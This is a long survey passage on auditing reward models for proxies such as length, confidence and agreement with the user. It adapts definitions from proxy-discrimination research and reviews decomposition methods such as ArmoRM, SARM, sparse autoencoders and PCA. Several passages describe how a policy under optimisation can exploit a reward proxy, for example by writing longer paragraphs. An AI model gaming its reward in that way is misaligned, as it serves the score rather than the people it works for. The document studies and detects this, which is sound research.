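Michael Tschantz criticizes this requirement in his survey *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, using the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals the user's sex, but sex barely narrows down the locker, so the number is a weak proxy under the two-way definition. Tschantz finds this counterintuitive, since the point of a proxy is to predict its target. Datta and colleagues told him that the number can yield a proxy if the program uses it to compute the locker room. That answer is sensible for a program with visible steps, but it depends on the auditor finding the step that computes the locker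 room.

Sharma (2026), who tests the inputs to lending models at the lender Upstart, raises a more practical problem in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Averages over a whole population can miss a small group of cases in which an input reveals a lot about the attribute. Suppose half of all responses agree with the user, and a feature is active on 1% of responses, all of which agree. Then $d$ is only about 0.01, because the feature is nearly always inactive. Sharma's test would look for the range of feature values in which the attribute is most concentrated. Here that is the range where the feature is active, and 100% of those responses agree.

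The threshold in that test depends on how common the attribute is. A fixed cut-off of 95% demands much stronger evidence for a rare attribute than for a common one. If half of the cases have the attribute, values in the range must be 19 times as likely among them as among the rest. If 3% have it, the values must be 614 times as likely. Sharma fixes this ratio, $B$, and derives the cut-off from it:

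$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of cases with the attribute. The test covers association only, so it could replace $d$ but not the measure of influence. Sparse autoencoders produce many features that are almost always inactive, so for them an auditor would do well to compute both $d$ and Sharma's measure.

### Why inputs and outputs can't settle the question

It would be simpler to have a definition that depended only on which outputs go with which inputs. Two programs that always gave the same output would then always get the same verdict. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can have all four of these properties:

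- **Explicit use:** if the protected attribute is an input and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use.
- **Preprocessing:** if a model has proxy use, it still has it after one input is replaced by a function of the others that always predicts that input.
- **Dummy:** adding or removing an input that the model ignores doesn't change the verdict.
- **Independence:** if the inputs are independent of the protected attribute, the model has no proxy use.

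The proof uses three bits. $X$ and $Z$ are independent fair coin flips, and $Y = X \oplus Z$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three bits are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

The model $Y \oplus Z$ has proxy use of $Z$ by explicit use, because changing $Z$ changes the output. By the dummy property, adding $X$ as an ignored input preserves this proxy use. $Y$ always equals $X \oplus Z$, so by preprocessing we can replace $Y$ with that expression, which gives $X \oplus Z \oplus Z$. The two copies of $Z$ cancel, so the output is just $X$. The model now ignores $Z$, so by the dummy property we can remove $Z$ as an input. The resulting model reads $X$ and outputs $X$, and by these steps it still has proxy use of $Z$. But $X$ is independent of $Z$, so by the independence property the model has none.

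Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying the properties to the program as written. The programs $X \oplus Z \oplus Z$ and $X$ always give the same output, but only the first has proxy use, because changing one copy of $Z$ alone changes its output. Their software treats sums that differ only in order as the same program, so $x_1 + x_3$ is a possible step in $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. This makes the result less sensitive to trivial rewriting.

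Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI*, prove that where a proxy exists, one can build two decision rules that agree on every real person even though only one of the rules depends on the protected attribute. In the German credit data, all the single applicants who want a car loan are male. A rule that approves single car buyers therefore makes the same decisions as one that approves single male car buyers. The rules differ only for single women buying cars, who do not appear in the data.

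Those missing women correspond to responses that don't occur in the audit distribution. If one reward model rewards word count and another rewards paragraph count, their scores may agree on every audited response but diverge once a policy starts writing very long paragraphs.

### One reward, two verdicts

A person can read the steps in a retailer's decision tree, but a reward model's code is mostly matrix multiplication. An auditor who splits the model's score into features is choosing how to represent the program.

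Suppose a reward model has two activations, $h_1 = Q + L$ and $h_2 = Q - L$, where $Q$ measures quality, $L$ measures length, and the two are uncorrelated with equal variance. The reward head adds the activations, so the score is $2Q$ and length cancels out. For linear models, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines association as a squared correlation and influence as a ratio of variances. By these definitions, $h_1$ has an association of 0.5 with length and an influence of 0.5 on the score. An auditor who splits the reward into activations may well report a proxy, while one who splits it into $Q$ and $L$ finds that length has a weight of zero and reports none.

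Both auditors are right about the decomposition they used. Whether a policy can exploit $h_1$ depends on whether the cancellation also holds for responses outside the audit. It can't if $h_2$ falls by exactly as much as $h_1$ rises whenever a response gets longer. But if that is only the usual pattern in the audited responses, the policy may learn to produce text that raises $h_1$ without lowering $h_2$.

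Sparse autoencoders don't remove the choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They shared only 30% of their features in one case, with 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B. The features also depend on the dictionary's size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

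The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across training runs carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and tend to be different ways of dividing up the same small set of directions. An auditor can therefore hope that a strong proxy will show up in most dictionaries, perhaps as a group of features rather than a single one.

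More flexible decompositions aren't necessarily better. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a common way of showing that a network carries out an algorithm, by finding a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. It proves that if the map can take any form, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a language task with 100% accuracy, though these models can't do the task. An auditor with that much freedom could find a length proxy in any reward model. The auditor should therefore fix the form of the decomposition before the search, and any report that a model has no length proxy should state that form.

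### Rival definitions

Tschantz breaks the many definitions of proxy discrimination into elements. These include capacity (how well a variable can stand in for the protected attribute), use (whether the model uses the variable), and "bottom line impact" (whether the final decisions are associated with the attribute). Other elements concern reasons, such as whether the model uses the variable because of its link to the attribute. The definition from Datta and colleagues requires capacity and use. Tschantz concludes that no definition is clearly the right one, and that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of related concerns.

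One of his examples shows that a variable can meet both conditions, capacity and use, and still be harmless. A genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia will rely on it heavily. Calling the test a proxy for race would be odd, because it is directly relevant to the disease. Similarly, a reward model might have a feature that detects worked steps in a maths solution. That feature is associated with length and influences the score, but the developers may want the model to reward worked steps. A component that meets both conditions is therefore a candidate proxy, and someone still has to judge whether it is acceptable.

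**Equal averages.** Demographic parity requires decisions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a reward model and a yes-or-no attribute, a simple version would require responses with and without the attribute to get the same average score. The masked retailer passes this test. A sound reward model could fail it, because if longer answers in the audit really are better, they should score higher on average.

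Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) discuss a well-known case of this kind in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted a lower share of women than men overall, but women had applied to more competitive departments. When department was accounted for, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether the overall gap is a problem depends on whether department choice is an acceptable explanation. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even once the acceptable explanations are chosen, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data and the decisions can determine in general whether the attribute also affects the decisions by other routes.

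**Indirect influence.** *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) measures a protected attribute's indirect influence by altering the other columns of a dataset, as little as possible, until the attribute can't be predicted from them. The resulting drop in the model's accuracy is the attribute's indirect influence. The method requires neither retraining nor access to the model's internals.

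Their method would flag the masked retailer, because half of its decisions change once purchases no longer reveal pregnancy. But it could also wrongly flag the innocent retailer. Hiding pregnancy means swapping some purchases of a1 for n1 or n2. Swapping to n1 leaves the decision unchanged, while swapping to n2 reverses it. The method treats both swaps as equally small changes, so the measured influence depends on an arbitrary choice between them. The method is also harder to apply to text, because a response has no columns to alter. The closest equivalent is to have a language model rewrite the response, which has the side effects that Reber and colleagues found.

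**Total causal effect.** Kilbertus and colleagues define a predictor as free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value, and letting everything downstream of it adjust, leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. In their linear example, a predictor $R = \lambda_P P + \lambda_X X$ uses a proxy $P$ and a feature $X$ that rises by $\beta$ for each unit of $P$. The total effect of $P$ is

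$$\lambda_P + \lambda_X \beta$$

and the predictor passes if this is zero. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_P$ to make it zero, so that the direct use of the proxy cancels its indirect effect.

The length bonus and paragraph penalty described earlier fit this formula because they cancel, making the total effect zero. This reward model would pass under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, but the length bonus would count as a proxy under Datta and colleagues' definition, because redrawing the bonus while keeping the paragraph count fixed changes the score.

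Association plus influence suits reward models better than the definition from Kilbertus and colleagues. They have a good case for lending, since applicants can't easily break the link between a proxy and its consequences. But a policy can break the link between words and paragraphs, and optimisation favours policies that do. Their definition also needs a causal graph of how the variables affect one another, which nobody has for free text.

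### Neural networks

Datta and colleagues tested their method on decision trees, random forests and linear models, and left deep learning to future work. A neural network written out as a program would be far too long to search step by step. The researchers also acknowledge that their software would miss a proxy made up of many different terms that each have a weak influence, like the 100 weak length features described earlier.

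Later research on neural networks often keeps the two-part structure without the formal definition. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) distinguishes between what someone can infer from a model's internal representation and how that information enters a prediction. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for suspicious features in text classifiers and removes them to see whether the predictions change. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, it found ten features that the classifiers BERT and RoBERTa both relied on. Removing a feature for the names of ethnic, religious and racial groups shifted the predicted probability by about 50 percentage points in each classifier. Removing another, for interjections, wasn't enough to shift BERT's predictions by itself but contributed in combination with others, so an audit that removed features one at a time would have missed it.

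A feature that contributes to a bias may not seem related to the attribute. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) identified the sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to racial and gender bias when a language model guessed people's professions. These features responded to formal, academic and technical language, so an auditor who searched the feature labels for "race" or "gender" would have missed them. Ablating features chosen by their contribution reduced the bias by 6% to 34%.

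*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) describes the case closest to the masked retailer. Tripathy and Buckmann gave the language model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations kept growing until nearly the last layer. When they added a multiple of this difference to the activations of 32 approved applications with White-associated names at a middle layer, almost all the approvals became rejections. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect.

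This isn't quite influence as Datta and colleagues define it. They swap in values from other real cases, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann had to multiply the natural difference, in some tests by as much as 40. Changing only the name changed the decision in just 22 of the 1,500 pairs. The experiment shows that the racial signal can drive decisions, but not whether it normally does. The signal could start to drive them under other conditions, though. An automated search found prompts that contained no request for racial bias but substantially reduced approvals for applicants with Black-associated names.

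The choice of decomposition mattered here too. The average difference gave a single direction that could reverse decisions, but sparse autoencoders at four layers of the same model yielded no feature related to race.

### Carrying the definition over to rewards

The formula for influence counts how often the output changes, which suits a yes-or-no decision such as whether to send an advertisement. But a reward is a number with many decimal places, so swapping in a different value of almost any feature changes it slightly, and nearly every feature would have an influence close to 1. An auditor can instead measure the size of the change, as the ratio of variances does, or count how often a swap changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, since best-of-N selection depends only on that order.

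Both association and influence depend on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that is unrelated to race worldwide, strongly related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta, and sees no obvious way to choose among these populations. Preference data partly settle this choice for a reward model, because they determine only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The swapped value should therefore come from another response to that prompt.

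This matters most for agreement. Length can be measured from the response alone, but agreement depends on what the user said, so the attribute $Z$ has to be a property of the prompt and response together. Swapping in an agreement feature's value from a different prompt would mix up two users' opinions. Expressed confidence is an intermediate case because it is visible in the response, but whether it is justified depends on the question.

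The analogy is weaker still because discrimination research usually starts from an attribute that the model isn't given, such as race, and looks for variables that stand in for it. A reward model always has access to a response's length. The independence property rules out proxy use only when a model's inputs are unrelated to the attribute, so it can never rule out the use of length. Race is also fixed before a bank makes its decision, whereas a policy in training can make its responses longer whenever that raises the score. A small influence that would hardly matter in a one-off decision can therefore grow under optimisation.

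*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) explains that US law prohibits employment decisions based on race or sex, but allows some practices that affect one group more than another if the business needs them. The law also treats hairstyle as a voluntary choice and not as a proxy for race, despite a strong correlation. The developers of a reward model have no legal list of protected attributes and no precedents for exceptions. They have to decide for themselves whether to protect, for example, short answers, hesitant answers or answers that contradict the user, and which exceptions to allow.

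## Choosing how to split the reward into features

An auditor has to choose the features before measuring association or influence. Some methods require a new reward model, designed so that people can see how it produces its score. Others decompose an existing model, and one analyses the preference data instead. The difference matters to a developer checking a model already in use, because a clean audit of a readable replacement is no evidence about the original.

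### Rated objectives

The most direct way to get readable features is to choose them in advance and train the model to predict a rating for each. ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), works this way. It is one of the two models that scored responses higher when they stated high confidence in the tests by Leng and colleagues.

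Wang and colleagues took 19 objectives from eight datasets in which people or language models had rated responses. The objectives include helpfulness, correctness, truthfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity, along with five for computer code. Ratings hold more information than preference labels, which are the same for a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 as for a pair rated 2 and 3. Some objectives are near duplicates, such as the two for helpfulness, but Wang and colleagues kept these separate because the raters differed. About 200 people in the United States rated one of the helpfulness datasets, and GPT-4 rated the other.

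Wang and colleagues started from an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B and froze its parameters. They used linear regression to predict each of the 19 ratings from the model's last activations. They then trained a small second network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This network reads only the prompt and outputs one non-negative weight per rating, with the weights adding up to 1, so safety can count heavily on a dangerous request and hardly at all on a maths problem.

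Most of the predicted ratings rose with predicted verbosity, and weights that can't be negative would have passed this bias on to the score. So Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from every objective:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\bigl(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\bigr)$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted rating for objective $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is its weight for prompt $x$. Each $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the adjusted objective has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4.

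Training ArmoRM took little compute, since the regression ran on an ordinary processor and the second network trained on one graphics card. The method needs many ratings, though, and the eight datasets together hold about 585,000 entries. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. The gain was largest on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8), while easy chat fell slightly, from 99.4 to 96.9. ArmoRM also learned from ratings that the original model never had, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting the reward by itself improves accuracy.

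For any response, an auditor can list ArmoRM's 19 ratings and their weights and see, for example, that a high score came mostly from helpfulness. But a proxy that nobody rated won't appear on the list. None of the 19 objectives measures expressed confidence. If a confident line raises the score, the decomposition can only show which ratings rose with it. If correctness is one of them, the auditor will see the answer reported as more correct, which is the mistake the audit should catch. Each predicted rating is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so a proxy can contribute to a rating without appearing in its name.

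Another weakness of the verbosity correction is that Wang and colleagues set each $\lambda_i$ using correlations over the whole dataset. The results of Fein and colleagues showed that such a correlation can be positive even in a model that penalizes long answers, and the correction would then increase the penalty. The weights $g_i$ also change with the prompt, so the weighted sum of the adjusted objectives may be correlated with verbosity even if none of them is individually.

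### Reward models built on sparse features

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require choosing objectives in advance, because it learns its dictionary from unlabeled text. Zhang and colleagues built their reward model, SARM, around one.

They first ran Llama 3 models on 50 million passages of web text, about a billion tokens, and collected activations from the layer halfway up. Most SAEs train on the activations at every token. Zhang and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because a reward depends on the meaning of a whole passage more than on single words. They then threw away the upper half of the language model and attached the SAE's encoder, the part that turns activations into features, to what was left. A linear head reads the features at the response's final token:

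$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Finally they trained the head and the remaining layers on 80,000 Skywork preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the encoder frozen.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, from an 8B model | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 | 71.8 |
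| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 |
| SARM, from a 3B model, three-quarters depth | 2.7 | 64.2 |
| SARM, from a 3B model, half depth | 2.0 | 62.5 |

The largest SARM beat every model that Zhang and colleagues compared it with, including one with 70 billion parameters. About two-thirds of its lead over the Skywork model comes from one of the benchmark's six parts, where questions have several equally good answers. The Skywork model scored higher on safety and factuality. Zhang and colleagues don't include an ordinary reward model built on the 3B model, so the loss of accuracy at that size is unknown.

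The SAE's pretraining contributes to the score. Replacing the pretrained encoder with an untrained layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4, and an SAE trained on every token gave 71.5. The score depended even more on which layer the SAE was attached to. In the 28-layer 3B model, it was 36.2 at layer 7, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21. The size of the dictionary and the number of active features barely affected accuracy. Training the SAE took 40 hours on a consumer graphics card, and training the reward model took 40 hours on a data-centre card.

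An auditor can use SARM to find proxies that nobody thought to name, if they read the example texts for each feature as well as its label. GPT-4o gave the label "ethical considerations" to one feature with a positive weight, but one of the three texts that Zhang and colleagues list for it is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask further questions. A similar line appears under another positive feature, labelled "guidance and support". Perhaps the reward model gives higher scores to responses with polite endings. A list of suspected proxies limited to length, confidence and agreement would miss this possibility. Three examples per feature are too few to confirm it, but an auditor could easily test it by scoring a matched pair of responses, one with the closing line and one without.

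Freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning. The layers below it keep learning from the preference pairs, and they could start sending a length signal into a feature that meant something else on web text. Zhang and colleagues rightly had GPT-4o write the labels after this training, because an auditor would have less reason to trust labels reused from the original SAE.

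In another experiment, they picked the feature most closely tied to safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and barely changed for other responses. The rise follows from the formula wherever the feature is active, but the experiment also shows that the feature is seldom active on other responses, or has little weight there. An auditor could therefore adjust it without changing other scores much.

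**SparseRM.** *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs less compute because it leaves the language model unchanged and uses SAEs that other researchers have already published. The researchers run preference pairs through the model and count how often each SAE feature is active on chosen and on rejected responses. They keep the 128 features most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. To score a new response, they take the inner product of its activations with each of these 256 feature directions and pass the results to a small neural network, which outputs the score.

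SparseRM works with about 1,000 labelled examples and trains less than 1% as many parameters as the usual methods. With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, it was more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, than four other reward models trained on the same small sets. It also beat most of them on two safety datasets.

The small network at the end is a drawback for an audit. Because it has a hidden layer, the score is not a weighted sum of the features, and each feature's effect depends on the values of the others. The selection step is still useful without the network. Its 256 features are a list of ways in which chosen and rejected responses differ, and an auditor can look there for signs of length or formatting. Liu and colleagues count how often a feature is active, not how strongly, so the list leaves out any feature that is active equally often in chosen and rejected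 responses but more strongly in one of them.

### Fitting an SAE to an existing reward model

SARM and SparseRM produce new reward models. To examine an existing model without changing it, an auditor can train an SAE on its activations and trace how each feature contributes to the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for this kind of analysis. The library treats the reward head's weights as a direction in activation space and measures everything else by how closely it aligns with that direction.

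Let $h$ be the last activations at the final token, $w$ the reward head's weights and $b$ a constant. The score is

$$r = w^\top h + b$$

The SAE rewrites $h$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i$, plus a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. The sum isn't exact, so we add the reconstruction error $e$:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + e$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives

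$$r = \underbrace{\sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)}_{\text{contributions}} + \underbrace{w^\top b_{\text{dec}} + b}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w^\top e}_{\text{leftover}}$$

Feature $i$ therefore contributes $c_i = f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$ to the reward, its activation times the alignment of its direction with the reward head. The alignment is the same for every response, so an auditor can compute it for the whole dictionary without running the model. In the proxy test, a component is a weighted sum of these contributions, with each weight between 0 and 1.

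For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the constant drops out:

$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i (f_{i,A} - f_{i,B})\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top (e_A - e_B)$$

Suppose response A scores 1.0 higher than B, and the two differ in three features.

| Feature | Alignment with the reward head | Activation in A | Activation in B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked steps | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
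| Bullet lists | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Hedging | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.7, so the leftover is 0.3. Bullet lists account for most of A's lead, but an auditor who ranked features by alignment alone would put them last, because their alignment is the smallest of the three.

Auditors should examine the leftover as carefully as the features. An SAE is trained to keep the total error small across all the activations, but the score depends on only one direction among them. Suppose the reward direction carries 1% of the variance in a reward model's 4,096 activations, and the SAE captures 95% of that variance. The missing 5% could then contain everything that determines the score. Auditors should report how much of the variation in score differences falls in the leftover, and test the leftover for association with each suspect attribute, as if it were one more feature.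 If the leftover tracks length, the score may depend on length even if the dictionary has no length feature.

The formula also assumes that nothing comes between the SAE and the reward head. In most language models, a normalisation step just before the head rescales the final activations by a factor that depends on all of them. Nadaf treats this step as part of the head's weights. An SAE fitted after the normalisation avoids the problem. For an SAE fitted before it, an auditor has to divide each contribution by the factor for that response, so the constant no longer cancels exactly between A and B. For an SAE at a middle layer, the formula gives only a feature's direct effect on the score and misses whatever the later layers compute from it.

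ArmoRM has no single reward direction, because its weights change with the prompt. Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 objectives' directions by default and can also return them separately. For an audit within prompts there is a better choice. Once the prompt is fixed, so are the weights, and ArmoRM's score is an ordinary weighted sum of the last activations with the direction

$$w(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,(w_i - \lambda_i\, w_{\text{verbosity}})$$

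where $w_i$ is the regression's weight vector for objective $i$. An auditor can use $w(x)$ in the contribution formula, one prompt at a time. That makes it possible to ask which SAE features lie behind the correctness rating, the kind of question that the 19 objectives can't answer by themselves.

The library can also split a score exactly, with no leftover, by using the model's layers instead of an SAE. Each layer of a language model adds the outputs of two blocks to the running activations. One block moves information between tokens, and the other processes each token separately. For a 32-layer model, the score is the sum of the contributions from these 64 outputs and the original token, plus a constant. But each layer mixes many functions, so someone who knows that layer 20 added 0.4 to the score learns little about whether length or confidence raised it.

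Fitting an SAE requires no preference labels and doesn't change the reward model, so the model's accuracy stays the same. But it requires the model's weights and activations, so an auditor can't use it on a reward model they can only query. Also, a feature's contribution is only a term in a sum, so the score might not drop by that amount if the feature were removed.

### Features of the preference data

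Reward models learn their proxies from preference data, so an auditor can also search that data for possible proxies. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this without a reward model.

One method turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts response B's embedding from response A's. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on these differences learns a dictionary of only 32 features, about four of which are active for a given pair. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B has more. Larger dictionaries mostly added duplicates and didn't predict the labels any better.

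GPT-5 then describes each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature's value is high. A smaller model checks each description by judging which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. Movva and colleagues discard any feature for which these judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's values. Checking five candidate descriptions for each of 32 features takes 48,000 judgements per dataset, which is probably the method's largest expense.

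The last step uses the labels. A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes the chance that A wins:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ separates the feature's effect from that of length. An auditor who suspects length should leave it out, and Movva and colleagues report that features resembling length then appear among the results.

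They applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and Reddit comments ranked by votes. The table gives some of the effects as percentage-point changes in win rate, with response length held equal.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
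| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The results suggest that whether raters prefer confident answers depends on the dataset. People marked down uncertainty in HH-RLHF and rewarded firm answers on Reddit, but in PRISM, where many conversations are about topics such as abortion and religion, they disliked both firm opinions and silence. Mixing these datasets gives the reward model conflicting training signals about confidence. Whether it rewards a confident answer may then depend on cues that distinguish the datasets.

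Hardly anyone would think to put sustainability on a list of attributes to test, yet annotators tended to reject answers that mentioned it. In the paper's preprint, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trace this to irrelevant answers, such as advice to rent or buy second-hand clothes when the user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

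The preprint also reports a test of whether such a finding is useful. In most of the LMArena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, the losing response had rightly refused a toxic request. Swapping the labels on the top 1,000 of these pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other parts didn't change noticeably.

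Movva and colleagues tested how much of the preferences 32 features explain by comparing them with an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. They measured AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won, so 0.5 is guessing. Over five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. In the average dataset, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. So on HH-RLHF, the features leave out most of what a reward model learns, which could include a proxy.

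The features appear to describe real reasons. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose a response, and 60.4% of their explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features and judged all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

The method is poorly suited to detecting agreement with the user, because the embeddings cover only the responses. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt barely improved predictions on average, though on HH-RLHF the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674 when they included interactions between prompt and response. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, where an auditor would most want to look for sycophancy.

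The features found in the data may also differ from those the reward model uses. A reward model can score longer responses higher even when the labels are balanced, as on RLCD, and it can fail to learn a cue that the labels contain. An auditor can partly address this by repeating the last step with the reward model's scores in place of the human labels. The regression then shows which of the 32 features predict the model's choices, and it requires only query access to the model.

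### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older and simpler way to find directions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, apply PCA to the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses in 550,000 pairs. Each direction $v_j$ serves as a small reward model that gives a response with activations $h$ the score $v_j^\top h$. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

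To suit a particular user or task, Luo and colleagues combine the directions using weights that depend on how well each one predicts a few sample choices:

$$r = \sum_j k_j\, v_j^\top h, \qquad k_j = \frac{e^{-L_j}}{\sum_m e^{-L_m}}$$

where $L_j$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss of direction $j$ on the samples. Five to 15 samples were enough, and nothing needs further training.

With activations from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, single directions did well on narrow tests. One predicted preferences about humour with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward head, but Luo and colleagues picked it as the best of 100 directions on the same test, which inflates the result. A fairer comparison uses weights set from five examples, which gave an average accuracy of 90.0% over five such tests, against 71.4% for the ordinary head. Replacing the principal components with 100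 random directions still gave 84.8%, so most of the improvement came from the five examples rather than from PCA.

The labels barely affect which directions PCA finds. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair reverses the sign of their difference, but this doesn't change the squares and products that PCA works from. The labels matter only through the average difference, which Luo and colleagues subtract first. The components are therefore the ways in which responses differ most, whether or not people care about those differences.

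Luo and colleagues argue that preference training leads to roughly the same directions, but their argument has a sign error. For small gaps in score, they derive the condition $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$ for the best direction $w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences and $\lambda$ is a positive penalty. They don't specify the constant $c$, but it comes from the approximation $1 - \sigma(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{t}{4}$, so it is $-\tfrac{1}{4}$. The condition then requires $\Sigma$ to have a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix cannot have, so the only solution is $w = 0$. The first component did give the best overall accuracy in their experiments with reward models. A likelier reason for this result is that they took the activations from models already trained on preferences, whose last layer should vary strongly along whatever the reward measures.

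For an audit, PCA has a use that Luo and colleagues don't pursue. The directions are at right angles and span the whole space, so they can rewrite an existing reward head exactly:

$$r = \sum_j (w^\top v_j)(v_j^\top h) + b$$

The split leaves no remainder that could contain a hidden proxy. The terms are also uncorrelated over the pairs used for the PCA, so their shares of the variance in score differences add up to 100%, and each term's share is its influence.

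Naming the components is much harder. Luo and colleagues didn't examine what each direction means. When Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE in their method with PCA, an average of only 4.9 of the 32 descriptions passed the check, compared with 19.6 for the SAE. An auditor using PCA can find that an influential term is associated with length, because that takes only a correlation, but is much less likely to notice something like sustainability.

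### Training a model to separate quality from the rest

The last approach builds the split into training. An earlier method, ODIN, gives a reward model one head for quality and another for length, but this works only for attributes the developer has named. Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid having to name attributes, so their model, CausalRM, divides the activations into a "causal" part that should determine the reward and a "non-causal" part that should hold everything else.

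A small network turns the last activations into two sets of numbers, $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$. A linear reward head uses only $z^c$, and a penalty limits how much information $z^c can hold$. Another network has to reconstruct the original activations from both sets, so the model can't just discard information. An adversary learns to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$, and training the rest of the model to make the adversary fail drives information about preferences out of $z^{nc}$.

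CausalRM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. It chose the better response 70.1% of the time on maths, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary model, and 72.3% of the time on dialogue, compared with 70.6%. On datasets unlike the training data, it led by 2.6 points in both areas. The average score it gave maths solutions stayed almost level as solutions got longer, while the ordinary model scored long solutions lower.

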